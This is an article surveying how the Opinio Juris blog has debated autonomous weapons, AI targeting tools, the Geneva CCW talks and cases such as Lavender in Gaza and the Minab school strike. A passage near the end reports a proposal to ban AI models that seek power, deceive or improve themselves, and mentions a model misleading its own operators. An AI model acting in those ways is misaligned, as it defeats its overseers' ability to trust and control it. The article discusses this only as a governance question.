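# Opinio Juris on autonomous weapons and military AI

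## The blog and the law its authors argue about

Opinio Juris is a group blog on international law. Its name is the Latin term for a state's belief that the law obliges it to act as it does, which together with actual practice makes customary law. Chris Borgen, Peggy McGuinness and Julian Ku, three legal scholars at American universities, founded the blog in 2005. Academics, military lawyers, diplomats and people from advocacy groups have since used it to argue in public, at greater length than newspapers allow and faster than law journals publish. Since at least 2008, some of those arguments have been about weapons that find and attack targets on their own, software that proposes targets to people, and the rules that should govern both.

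### Editors, partners and guests

More than 3,000 people in over 70 countries read the blog on an average day, according to its *About* page, and courts, arbitrators and government officials have cited its posts. In 2007 John Bellinger, then the US State Department's chief lawyer, wrote there as a guest and became the first American official to blog on international law in an official capacity.

The present set-up dates from 2018. Ku and Kevin Jon Heller, who had joined in 2006, took over the daily running, most other members moved to emeritus status, and the blog gained a partner in the International Commission of Jurists, a Geneva-based organisation of judges and lawyers that dates from 1952. The relaunch notice, *Opinio Juris 2.0* (2018), promised that the blog would keep its editorial independence, something the Commission had itself insisted on. (The same notice puts the blog's birth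 in 2004. The Expert Institute, in an outside profile, gives January 2005.)

The blog's *Contributors* page now lists Heller, Ku, Alonso Gurmendi Dunkelberg, Priya Pillai, Angela Mudukuti and Mohsen al Attar as members. The most important person on the page for military AI is Jessica Dorsey, the managing editor, who teaches international law at Utrecht. She wrote or co-wrote at least nine of the recent posts under the blog's *Autonomous Weapons* heading. She discloses in her posts that she also belongs to a group of academics and civil society organisations that advises the Dutch Ministry of Defence.

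Anyone with expertise may send in a guest post. Under the rules on the *Submissions* page, a post should be 1,200 to 2,000 words long, without footnotes, and its author must disclose relevant affiliations. The blog's members, who are specialists, vet each piece themselves rather than using anonymous referees as a journal would. They usually decide within two weeks and warn contributors to expect at least one round of revision. Outsiders propose symposia, which are runs of posts on one theme, and choose the topic, the timetable and the initial list of authors for their proposal. The blog asks that these lists be diverse in ideas, race, gender and geography.

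### From robot soldiers to killer robots

Opinio Juris discussed autonomous weapons some years before there was a campaign about them. In May 2008 Kenneth Anderson, a law professor at American University and then a regular member of the blog, published *The Ethically Ideal Autonomous Battlefield Robot as Ethically Ideal Human Soldier*. He asked what one would want to program into a robot that could decide for itself whether to fire. He doubted the natural answer, that it should act as an ideal soldier would, because a robot has no moral worth and so has no claim to protect itself by sacrificing civilian lives. A soldier does have moral worth, which raises the question of how much that may count against the lives of civilians. Anderson recalled putting this question to the philosopher Michael Walzer, who replied that the line between combatants and civilians could not survive if soldiers'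 lives, simply as lives, were ever weighed against civilians' lives.

Anderson also briefly considered a safety margin in which the machine would only advise and a person would decide whether to fire. But he wrote that in house-to-house fighting, people might come to depend totally on the advisory computer, which would leave human control "more theoretical than real". Much of what the blog has published on targeting software since 2024 is about that worry.

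Anderson returned to the topic in May 2012 with *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers*, which introduced a paper he had written with the law professor Matthew Waxman. They argued against a treaty on the grounds that automation arrives in steps. Engineers first automate the flying of a fighter aircraft to compete with an enemy doing the same. Parts of the flight then happen faster than a pilot can react, so the weapons have to keep up. Nobody has set out to build an autonomous weapon, and there is no single step at which a ban would apply. Anderson and Waxman therefore preferred gradual regulation, in which each state reviews each new system against existing law and explains publicly, in technical detail, why it passes. They wanted the United States to overcome its habit of secrecy and do this soon, before international expectations hardened around those who wanted either unrealistic prohibitions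 or hardly any limits.

In the comments under that post, Michael W. Lewis wrote that he had never met anyone, at any level of command, who supported using lethal force without human oversight. But he thought that if courts made commanders strictly liable for every civilian death, a commander might leave the decision to a machine if it made fewer errors than a person. Ian Henderson asked what a person in the loop adds if the operator has "no independent means to verify the target". He pointed to cases in which crews of Patriot air-defence batteries had trusted the system's identification and fired on their own side.

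Six months later the argument moved beyond academia. Human Rights Watch argued in *Losing Humanity* (2012), a 50-page report, that fully autonomous weapons would lack the human qualities that restrain the killing of civilians, and that the difficulty of holding anyone accountable would weaken the law's power to deter. A coalition of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots on 22 April 2013, according to *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015), a *Yale Law Journal* article.

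Anderson answered the campaign that November in *Autonomous Weapons and a Campaign for a Treaty Ban* (2013). He and Waxman argued that the states most likely to abuse such weapons would ignore a ban, and that nobody could draw a clear line between legal and illegal versions because the same system might run with or without effective human control. They also argued that machines might do better than soldiers, who panic, tire and get angry. This last point was a forecast, and they admitted that no one could say how much harm automation would prevent. Their point about the difficulty of drawing a line was stronger, and diplomats in Geneva have spent years on that problem.

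Borgen had suggested that the immediate legal questions "may have to do more with international business transactions" than with the law of war. Jeroen van den Boogaard, then at the Netherlands Defence Academy, quoted him in 2016 when reporting on an expert meeting on autonomous weapons held by the International Committee of the Red Cross. He has followed the subject on the blog since. He is now a legal counsel at the Dutch foreign ministry and writes in a personal capacity. He announced the 2024 symposium and closed a seven-part series on the report that government experts in Geneva adopted on 4 September 2026, according to *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026).

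### Two symposia

In 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), and the term "responsible AI" began to replace "killer robots". Lena Trabucco and Magda Pacholska made responsible AI the theme of a symposium they convened on the blog in April 2024. In *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, they wrote that responsible AI was difficult to argue against but that its meaning in practice remained elusive. They found the public debate polarised and the research confined to separate disciplines. They wanted to bring people from those disciplines together, combine technical and operational knowledge with legal knowledge, and publish something useful before the next REAIM summit, in Seoul that September. They asked readers to keep reading even when the contributions contradicted one another.

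Eleven posts followed. Jack Shanahan, a retired American lieutenant general, opened with a scheme for ranking military AI by risk. Rebecca Crootof wrote *Front- and Back-End Accountability for Military AI* while she was a visiting scholar at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and noted that she did not speak for it. Lauren Sanders described Australia's system of controls. Marta Bo and Dorsey wrote one post on targeting software, and Georgia Hinds wrote another. Other posts covered unintended attacks, great-power rivalry, human agency and the role of emotions. Jimena Viveros wanted AI-powered drone swarms to count as weapons of mass destruction, and Gary Corn ended the week with a post on the problem of accountability.

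The second symposium, in July 2026, was smaller and came out of a book that its three conveners were editing for Oxford University Press. They were Nick Wobma and Maria Tolppa, of the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited research and training centre in Tallinn, and Kubo Mačák, a professor at Exeter. All the contributors had written chapters for the book and had spoken at the centre's conference in May. In the four posts, Marco Roscini wrote about the duty to ensure respect for the law, Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja about legal reviews, Corn about AI that deceives enemy sensors, and Viveros about governance across the military and civilian worlds. In *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Wobma, Tolppa and Mačák described the question behind all four as whether lawyers can interpret the existing rules so that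 they still work, or whether states need new ones.

Affiliations matter here, although nobody hid them. All five conveners worked at institutions in NATO countries, Trabucco at a centre of the US Naval War College. Corn and Viveros wrote in both symposia. Human Rights Watch, which did much to start the public argument, had no author in either. People close to armed forces have rare knowledge of how militaries buy, test and use these systems. They also tend to assume that armed forces will use AI and to ask how the law should govern that use. Wobma and colleagues wrote that their contributors shared the premise that AI does not make existing law obsolete. Someone can accept that premise and still want a treaty, but a reader who relied only on these two symposia would hear less from people who want some of the weapons banned.

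Such people appear elsewhere on the blog. Before the Geneva experts met in 2026, the blog ran a mini-symposium whose authors, listed under *Autonomous Weapons*, included Alexander Kmentt, an Austrian ambassador and one of the architects of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons.

### Three rules and two duties

Nearly all these writers base their arguments on international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how wars are fought. Many call it the law of armed conflict. Three of its rules govern attacks.

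Distinction requires an attacker to aim only at fighters and objects of military use, never at civilians or their homes. In 2008 Anderson called this rule categorical, because no military gain can justify an exception. Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Anderson thought this rule very hard to turn into machine instructions because someone has to weigh, for example, dead civilians against a destroyed radar, and the two have no common unit. The rule of precautions requires an attacker to do what is feasible to avoid civilian harm, by checking the target, choosing the weapon and time carefully, warning people where possible, and calling off the attack if the facts change.

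Proportionality and precautions both depend on what an attacker could know and do at the time. Civilian deaths therefore do not automatically make a strike unlawful, and a strike may have been reckless even if it killed no civilians.

A further duty applies well before any attack. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The Protocol prescribes no procedure, and no outside body checks the result. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) calls such reviews a legal obligation "for many states". Not every state has ratified the Protocol. The United States has not, though it reviews its weapons under its own policy.

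A writer on Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, replied to Anderson's 2008 post that the strictness of an Article 36 review depends partly on whether one sees an autonomous machine as a weapon or as a kind of soldier. A weapon fails the review if by its nature it cannot tell civilians from fighters, or if nobody can control its effects after release, so the burden of proof lies on its designers. But soldiers have a legal duty only to try to tell civilians from fighters. If lawyers come to treat the robot as a kind of soldier, its makers need to show only that it errs less often than people do. The title of Anderson's post had already nudged readers toward seeing the robot as a soldier.

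Common Article 1, which opens all four Geneva Conventions of 1949, is shorter and vaguer. States undertake "to respect and to ensure respect" for the Conventions in all circumstances. The duty to respect binds a government and its own forces. Lawyers dispute how far the duty to ensure respect extends, and whether it makes a state answerable for what its allies do. The article is useful to writers on AI because it isn't limited to the moment of attack. Roscini, for example, applies it to design, testing and purchase.

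### A drone and a screen

Suppose a brigade launches a drone over a valley to destroy mobile radars. The drone circles for an hour, compares what its sensors pick up with stored profiles, finds a match and dives. An officer chose the valley, the hour and the type of target, but no one chose this particular radar. The drone is an autonomous weapon system (AWS) because, once activated, it identifies, selects and engages a target without intervention by a human operator.

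Now suppose the same officer sits at a screen. Software has combined drone footage, intercepted calls and older reports, and has put a building at the top of a list as a probable command post. The officer reads the entry and approves it, and an aircraft with a human pilot bombs the building. The software is an AI decision-support system (AI-DSS), which does not fire weapons and leaves the formal decision to a person.

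The three rules apply in both cases but constrain the officer at different points. With the drone, the officer must judge proportionality before launch, when the radars have not been found and bystanders may not yet be there. Precautions therefore mean limits on area and time, and perhaps a way to recall the drone. With the software, the officer can in principle look again, wait or refuse. Whether the officer can do so in practice depends on how many entries arrive in an hour and what the officer can check them against. Henderson raises the same question about the Patriot crews.

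Even the definition of an AWS is disputed. A US Defense Department directive of November 2012 covered any weapon that, once switched on, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator". Under that definition, Anderson and Waxman could count Patriot, the Phalanx gun on warships and Israel's Iron Dome as existing examples, although human operators activate them and can override them. *Losing Humanity*, published the same month, put fully autonomous weapons as much as 20 to 30 years away. This difference helps explain why the two sides disagreed about whether a ban was practical. The Geneva experts have provisionally settled on "identify, select, and engage" in the 18 December 2025 version of their draft, known as the rolling text. That wording excludes software that leaves the decision to an officer.

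### The forum in Geneva

The experts work under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with a general framework and five protocols on particular kinds of weapon. States can add protocols, so the treaty suits rules on what UN documents call lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. Its members first met on the subject in May 2014 and later assigned it to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). According to Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*, the group proceeds on the basis that IHL applies in full to these weapons. Whether IHL is enough to regulate them remains an open question.

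The CCW decides by consensus, so a single objecting state can block even a decision to start negotiating, as the Carnegie Council points out. The UN General Assembly decides by majority, and in December 2025 it passed a resolution on LAWS with 164 votes in favour. In November 2026 the CCW's 128 parties considered a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument but could not agree on one, Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

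## Whether autonomous weapons need a new treaty

On 4 September 2026 the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted its final report by consensus, with a set of elements that states could turn into a treaty. Eleven weeks later, the CCW's parties failed to agree on treaty negotiations.

Three posts on the blog led up to that session and drew on talks at a regional security meeting in April. Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, wrote the first; Alexander Kmentt wrote the second; and Netta Goussac, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, wrote the third. The seven-part series that van den Boogaard closed came after the session. In the sixth part, Dorsey traced how the ideas of responsibility and accountability changed across versions of the rolling text.

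### A text with two readings

In 2023, the CCW's parties told the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, which monitors autonomous weapons issues for the Stop Killer Robots campaign. An instrument can be a treaty, a declaration or a set of guidelines, so states that wanted a treaty and states that opposed one could work on the same paragraphs.

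The Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised those paragraphs from 2024 onwards. In the December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS described such a system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weaponry and other technology that can pick out a target and attack it on its own. A launcher on one vehicle and a sensor on another can therefore make up a single system. Because the system only has to be capable of attacking on its own, an air-defence battery that can fire by itself seems to qualify even while its crew has it set to wait for their approval. The definition covers a wide class of systems and doesn't try to draw the line between legal and illegal weapons that Anderson and Waxman thought nobody could draw. It leaves the rules on human judgment and control to separate acceptable uses from unacceptable ones.

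States disagree about what those rules add. The group adopted its final report by consensus, but Türkiye expressed reservations, according to a UN transcript. It understood references to control and human judgment as creating no legal standard beyond existing IHL and not requiring constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also held that the group's work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one.

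Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) presented the same report as a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty, though one that understated how far the talks had got. EJIL:Talk!'s analysis of the characterisation is subtitled *Consensus Without Agreement?*, a question that applies to the whole report. A treaty containing the elements would clarify the law but change little if they only restate IHL. If they go further, some of the states that accepted them will say they never agreed to go beyond IHL.

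The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role as guardian of IHL, wants a treaty that goes further. In a working paper for the final session, the ICRC (2026) asked states to keep the existing elements and add two more, a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly and a rule limiting all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. A radar or a tank is military by nature, whereas a house becomes a lawful target only if, say, fighters turn it into a command post. Under the ICRC's proposal, the drone that hunts radars over a valley could therefore be allowed, but a drone that hunts people carrying rifles or looks for houses in military use could not, however accurate its software.

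With the two additions, the machine would no longer make some of the hardest judgments. A sensor may recognise a tank by its shape, but a wounded fighter, whom IHL protects from attack, can look much the same from above as a fighter taking cover. However, a state would have to give up some weapons that it might be able to use lawfully in certain circumstances. That is a new prohibition, which Türkiye's reading of the report rules out.

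Earlier in 2026 In den Bosch, the chair, said that the report would contain no recommendations and that the Review Conference in November should decide what came next, according to another UN transcript.

### Geneva or New York

Kmentt, the Austrian ambassador, wanted that conference to choose negotiations. *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium* (2026) reproduces, as delivered, the ambassador's speech to the ASEAN Regional Forum, where Southeast Asian states discuss security with other powers. Kmentt started from the point that the principles of IHL "were written for humans", and described the GGE's text as translating them into the conditions of autonomous warfare. In Kmentt's account, the text ties the effects of force to human agency, so that someone remains answerable for them. For the radar-hunting drone, such a translation might turn the duty to take feasible precautions into limits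 on the area it searches and how long it flies.

Kmentt fears that without such rules, competition between armed forces will become a race to the bottom that undermines existing law. He also warns of unintended engagements, escalation and the spread of these weapons to armed groups. Austria's position is therefore about more than a gap in existing law. States could all accept that IHL applies in full and still need to agree on how to apply it to a machine, if only because each would otherwise decide for itself, based partly on what its rivals might do.

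Kmentt also acknowledged gaps in the Geneva text. Because the GGE concentrates on IHL, it says little about peace and security, proliferation, human rights law or international criminal law. IHL governs only armed conflict, but police forces and border guards may also use autonomous weapons. Another weakness is that the CCW has only 128 parties, while the UN has 193 members. Kmentt said Southeast Asia was particularly thinly represented. In January 2026 the chair presented changes to the text at an online meeting for observers, including states outside the convention, as Acheson reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (2026). Observers can comment but have no part in the decisions, which are left to the parties.

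Austria therefore pursued the issue at the General Assembly in New York. Seventy states joined a statement on LAWS in 2022, and a year later Austria and ten partners, including Brazil, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, put forward the Assembly's first resolution on them. In it, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The Assembly set up informal consultations on the resulting report in 2024, and called on the GGE to finish its elements in 2025. Kmentt said that these resolutions "democratize" the discussion, since every country may face the weapons even if only a few develop them. He argued that no single forum could deal with the whole problem, and Austria did not present the Assembly as a replacement for Geneva. Kmentt also argued that pressure from New York would help the GGE finish work that it had nearly completed after ten years.

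Resolution 80/57 passed on 1 December 2025 with 164 votes in favour, 6 against and 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Hassan Khoder, a doctoral candidate at the University of Cologne who specialises in autonomous cyber weapons, opened a post on the blog by complaining that nobody had analysed this vote adequately. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and this one did not call for treaty negotiations, so a government could have voted yes because it wanted a treaty or because it wanted the experts to carry on talking. Stop Killer Robots called the omission of treaty negotiations extremely disappointing and regretted that the Assembly had merely encouraged "further exchanges" without saying what form they should take.

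Other counts come closer to measuring support for a treaty. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. By August 2026 the number had passed 70, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), including 66 parties to the CCW, just over half of the membership. Midway through the November conference, the campaign published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That count measures support for a binding instrument in general, which a state can want without liking this draft. Even the lowest of these figures, 42, is large for a forum in which a single state can block a decision.

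### What happened in November

Russia blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty at the Geneva conference, according to a Guardian account relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). An overwhelming majority of the states present wanted a mandate leading to a binding treaty, and Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had led a push to negotiate one within a year. The other delegations could not overcome Russia's objections, and the conference, due to end on 20 November, broke up without a mandate just before five the next morning.

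They settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be legally binding. The experts will go on drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the result should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. On paper this is a small advance, since the group previously had to formulate only elements of an instrument and now has to produce the instrument. But the 2023 mandate also postponed the question of whether it should be binding, and the experts must now answer that question under the same consensus rule under which the majority failed in November. A state that opposes a treaty can accept the drafting and then withhold its consent at the end, without having to persuade anyone.

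The Guardian also noted that the CCW had produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. Its parties did add a protocol in 2003, but it deals mainly with clearing unexploded munitions after a war. When earlier CCW talks stalled or produced too little, governments that wanted more negotiated elsewhere. They concluded treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, both without the United States, Russia or China. Kmentt helped build the case for the nuclear ban treaty, which 122 states adopted at a UN conference in 2017 and no nuclear-armed state has joined.

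That record supports the old objection by Anderson and Waxman that the states most likely to abuse autonomous weapons would ignore a ban. The objection is strongest for a treaty whose value depends entirely on a few powerful states. It is weaker if Kmentt is right about the market. The ambassador told the ASEAN meeting that autonomous weapons "are not WMD" (weapons of mass destruction) and that manufacturers will sell them fairly cheaply and in large numbers. If so, the states willing to join a treaty include many possible buyers, sellers and makers of parts. By refusing to trade, they could slow the spread of the weapons even if Russia stayed out, though that would not protect soldiers or civilians within reach of Russian drones.

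### One authority for all AI

Jimena Viveros, who runs the company IQuilibriumAI and has sat on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, had proposed in 2024 that drone swarms be classed as weapons of mass destruction. Her view differs from Kmentt's but doesn't flatly contradict it, because he was speaking of autonomous weapons in general and of how easily they spread. A large enough swarm might kill a great many people, but a commander could also choose to send just ten of the same drones against ten tanks. Governments restrict nuclear weapons partly by guarding scarce materials such as enriched uranium, and a drone swarm needs nothing comparable. The label would therefore reflect how much harm a swarm could do without giving governments a way to control it.

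In *Piercing the Veil* (2026), her post for the second symposium, Viveros makes a much larger proposal than her earlier one. She accepts that existing international law applies to AI, whatever the technology, but denies that lawyers can stretch it to cover every new use. She thinks the problem is that civilian and military AI are given separate rules when companies and armed forces no longer keep the two apart. Starlink, which sells internet access to civilians, has carried Ukrainian military communications. The US military has made executives from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab lieutenant colonels.

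AI governance, however, is split between civilian and military forums. In August 2025 the UN set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, both limited to non-military matters. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. On the military side, Viveros respects the GGE's expertise, but states have used consensus there as a "veto power". She argues that this division lets developers and governments choose the least demanding forum and leaves the rules weakest in the grey zone between war and peace.

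She proposes banning fully autonomous weapons and AI-DSS that have no human oversight and use violence unpredictably. The bans would also cover AI in the development or use of weapons of mass destruction, AI for mass surveillance, generative AI in any safety-critical system, and models that seek power, deceive, carry out cyberattacks on their own or improve themselves recursively. Less dangerous AI would be subject to safeguards that increase with the risk. A single independent global body with enforcement powers would set these limits and verify that states and companies complied.

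Viveros is persuasive about the boundary between civilian and military AI. A camera system that a city buys to find stolen cars can help an army find people, and a treaty confined to weapons will not cover it in time. Her list of bans is harder to defend as it stands. She puts a weapon that kills without oversight in the same category as a language model in a hospital's safety system, although the language model might well be safe after enough testing. She also includes deceptive behaviour without specifying who is deceived. Corn wrote in the same symposium about AI that fools enemy sensors, and IHL has always allowed armies to trick each other within limits. A model that misleads its own operators poses a different danger and needs a different rule.

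Getting states to agree would also be difficult. *Navigating the Governance of Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, by Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Mahmoud Javadi in the 2024 symposium, attributes this to a vicious circle. One state fears what a rival's army will do with advanced AI, so it restricts the rival's access to civilian technology. The rival retaliates, builds its own supply and becomes suspicious of any talks on military AI, because new limits might serve as a pretext for wider restrictions. Distrust grows, and the first state sees more reason for its controls.

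Their main example was the American restriction on exports of advanced chips to China from October 2022, which Japan and the Netherlands supported. China responded by requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, metals that chipmakers need. In November 2023 it abstained on the General Assembly's first LAWS resolution, although it had earlier spoken in favour of a ban. Qiao-Franco and Javadi linked that abstention to the chip dispute. The sequence fits their account, but one vote is weak evidence of a motive. China's position may also have changed less than they suggest, because the ban it had supported concerned the use of fully autonomous weapons and not their development.

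Later events support the general argument better than the particular mechanism. *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu and Harjani, 2026), a paper from a Singapore research institute, named geopolitical tension as one of two key factors dividing the GGE. But the objections that decided the November conference came from Russia, which is fighting a war in which drones cause much of the killing. A government fighting such a war has reasons to keep its options open that have little to do with semiconductors and would remain even if relations between Washington and Beijing improved.

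Qiao-Franco and Javadi also raised practical difficulties that apply to the global body Viveros wants. Software crosses borders without leaving much trace. Inspectors can count missiles, but to inspect software they would have to work out what millions of lines of code can do, including functions with both harmless and harmful uses. And a customer may never possess the system, only rent access to it from a data centre in another country. Viveros rightly says that verification is what makes an agreement real, but her post does not explain how inspectors would overcome these difficulties. Qiao-Franco and Javadi proposed starting more modestly with Track II diplomacy, unofficial talks among scientists, engineers and company leaders, from which a framework open to all states might later grow. Such talks could produce verification methods that officials are not yet willing to discuss, but they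 could not have changed Russia's answer in November.

### The soldier in the comparison

Kevin Jon Heller, who has helped to run the blog since 2018, questions the view of human soldiers that many supporters of a ban take for granted. In a debate he started in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, he argued that critiques of AWS idealise soldiers as people who see clearly, reason well and feel compassion at the right moment. Real soldiers are often frightened, exhausted or angry, and decades of psychological research show that people in such states perceive and decide badly. Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic replied in 2025, as did Marta Bo, who had written with Dorsey on targeting software in the 2024 symposium. Heller then published a rejoinder.

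The argument seriously weakens one part of the case for a ban. *Losing Humanity* had relied on human qualities that restrain killing, but anyone who does so has to consider the massacres people commit as well as their acts of mercy. If a machine would kill fewer civilians than the soldiers it would replace, its lack of feeling is a weak reason to forbid it.

Whether an autonomous weapon would kill fewer people depends on the machine and where it is used, and a low average death toll can hide a serious kind of error. Unlike one frightened soldier's misjudgment, a fault in recognition software is present in every copy, and an enemy who finds it can exploit it repeatedly. Automation also does not remove the people Heller distrusts. Engineers decide how sure the software must be before it attacks, officers decide where to send it, and both can be biased or careless long before a launch.

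Heller's comparison also assumes that autonomous weapons should be held to the standard for soldiers. Anderson's critic on Duck of Minerva had distinguished that standard from the stricter one for weapons, under which the poor record of human troops is no excuse. Nor does Heller's argument weaken Kmentt's worries about escalation and cheap exports, since a weapon that aims better than a tired conscript may spread faster as a result.

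Heller's view matters most for the amount of human control, the part of the GGE's text on which states disagree most. If people judge badly under fire, a rule requiring a person to decide when to fire could lead to more civilian deaths. A rule requiring an officer to set the area, hours and type of target in advance would let the officer decide under less pressure, but with less knowledge of who will be near the target.

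## AI that recommends targets, from Gaza to Iran

The Geneva drafts don't cover software that only recommends targets, because a person still makes the decision. Since 2024 the blog's authors have argued about how much that person really decides when recommendations arrive faster than anyone can check them. Their examples come mainly from Israel's war in Gaza and the American and Israeli war against Iran.

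### Three posts about Gaza

On 3 April 2024 the magazine +972 published an investigation of Lavender, software that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reportedly used to mark people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The magazine had already reported on the Gospel, a similar system that marks buildings. Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey drew on both reports in a symposium post the next day.

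Bo and Dorsey (2024), in *The 'Need' for Speed*, cite +972's figures that the IDF once produced 50 targets a year and that the Gospel could produce more than 100 a day. An Israeli official told +972 that there was "no time to delve deep into the target" and that work was judged by the number of targets. Other sources described bombing junior operatives in their family homes, often with unguided bombs, under a policy that accepted up to 20 civilian deaths for each operative. Bo and Dorsey doubt that an army working this way can do everything feasible to verify its targets, or take constant care to spare civilians, as IHL requires.

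They also rely on research into automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. Stress, time pressure and complexity strengthen this bias. The Patriot crews who fired on their own side are an older example. Bo and Dorsey add action bias, a preference for acting even when waiting would be better. A long list of targets encourages both biases because there is always another entry to approve.

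In +972's account, people, not the software, set the allowance of 20 deaths and chose the unguided bombs. They could have done the same with a handwritten list, but the software made the list much longer. One officer said that if an attack fell through, another 36,000 people were waiting.

Bo and Dorsey take the reported accuracy of 90 per cent to mean that the IDF knew in advance that one target in ten would be unlawful. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 men reportedly on Lavender's list would have been listed wrongly. The number of them the IDF then attacked would depend on whether anyone caught the errors.

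Two Israeli researchers, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, replied on 20 April that the IDF has people to do that. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield* (2024), they write that Lavender is used very early in the process. An intelligence officer's proposal then goes to a "target room", where legal advisers, engineers, operational advisers and more senior intelligence officers examine and sometimes reject it. According to the IDF, the Gospel also shows analysts the information behind each recommendation.

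Mimran and Dahan said the practice that +972 described was alarming if the report was accurate. They conceded that automation bias is hard to avoid in intense fighting. They wanted a separate authority to approve every target, and they wanted Israel to review the Gospel and Lavender under Article 36 even though it has not joined the Protocol. But their account of the target room describes a procedure and can't show whether officers followed it in October 2023.

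Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher in Canada, thought both accounts could be largely true. Elliott (2024) suggests in *Expedient or Reckless?* that the Israeli authors described what the tools were for, while +972's sources described how people used them after the Hamas attack of 7 October. On Elliott's reading, Lavender searches for people who fit attributes that somebody has chosen. Narrow attributes give an analyst a useful place to start, but if they are as broad as any man of fighting age with some connection to Hamas's administration, a match is almost no evidence that the man is a lawful target. The magazine's sources alleged that an intelligence unit had loosened the attributes in the first weeks of the war.

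Elliott then used Israel's own figures to estimate how long lawyers had to review each target. The air force announced that it had hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. According to Mimran, the responsible command had no more than 50 lawyers, and Elliott guessed that perhaps ten were reviewing targets at any one time. If they took no breaks, each target would get about 17 minutes of one lawyer's time. (The 20 seconds that +972 reported was the time an intelligence analyst spent approving a name.) Seventeen minutes may be enough to review a rocket-launching site that the IDF had examined before, but it is very little for a family's house.

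In the comments, a former American military lawyer named Cox disputed almost every step of this argument. Cox wrote that commanders can apply the law without a lawyer reading each file, that intelligence and operations staff ought to work closely together, and that Elliott had built an accusation of mass war crimes on hearsay from unnamed people. Elliott answered that Israel itself cites legal review as evidence that its strikes are lawful, and pointed out that it had no troops inside Gaza on 8 October who might have needed urgent air support. Cox is right that the law does not require a lawyer's approval for every strike, but a government that cites legal review as evidence has to show that its lawyers had time to do it.

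Later accounts have narrowed the dispute a little. The IDF does not deny that Lavender exists, but describes it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom the IDF may attack. A later article in *JUSTICE* repeats that legal advisers review what the software proposes. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, concluded that the evidence pointed to speed more than accuracy as the purpose. The 20-second figure and the ten per cent error rate come from +972's unnamed sources, and Elliott noticed that the IDF had not explicitly denied the 20-second figure. *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, called the magazine's accounts exceptionally troubling, but only if "taken at face value".

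Bo and Dorsey also complained that states had left this software unregulated because a person formally makes the decision and because much of the technology also has civilian uses. Dorsey and Bo (2025) later developed the case at length in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the opening day of the war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck a primary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. They killed at least 157 people. UN investigators counted 123 children among them (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). In May the head of US Central Command conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe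 of Iran school strike*), but the inquiry was still unpublished in late October.

Taylor Kate Woodcock, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, and Dorsey wrote about the strike that July in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026). They think it is too narrow to ask whether an AI system mistook the school for a military building. They begin with press reports that American analysts knew parts of the military's target database for Iran were out of date. A former analyst said in a television documentary that facility records had gone years without review, although the rules required a check every three to five years.

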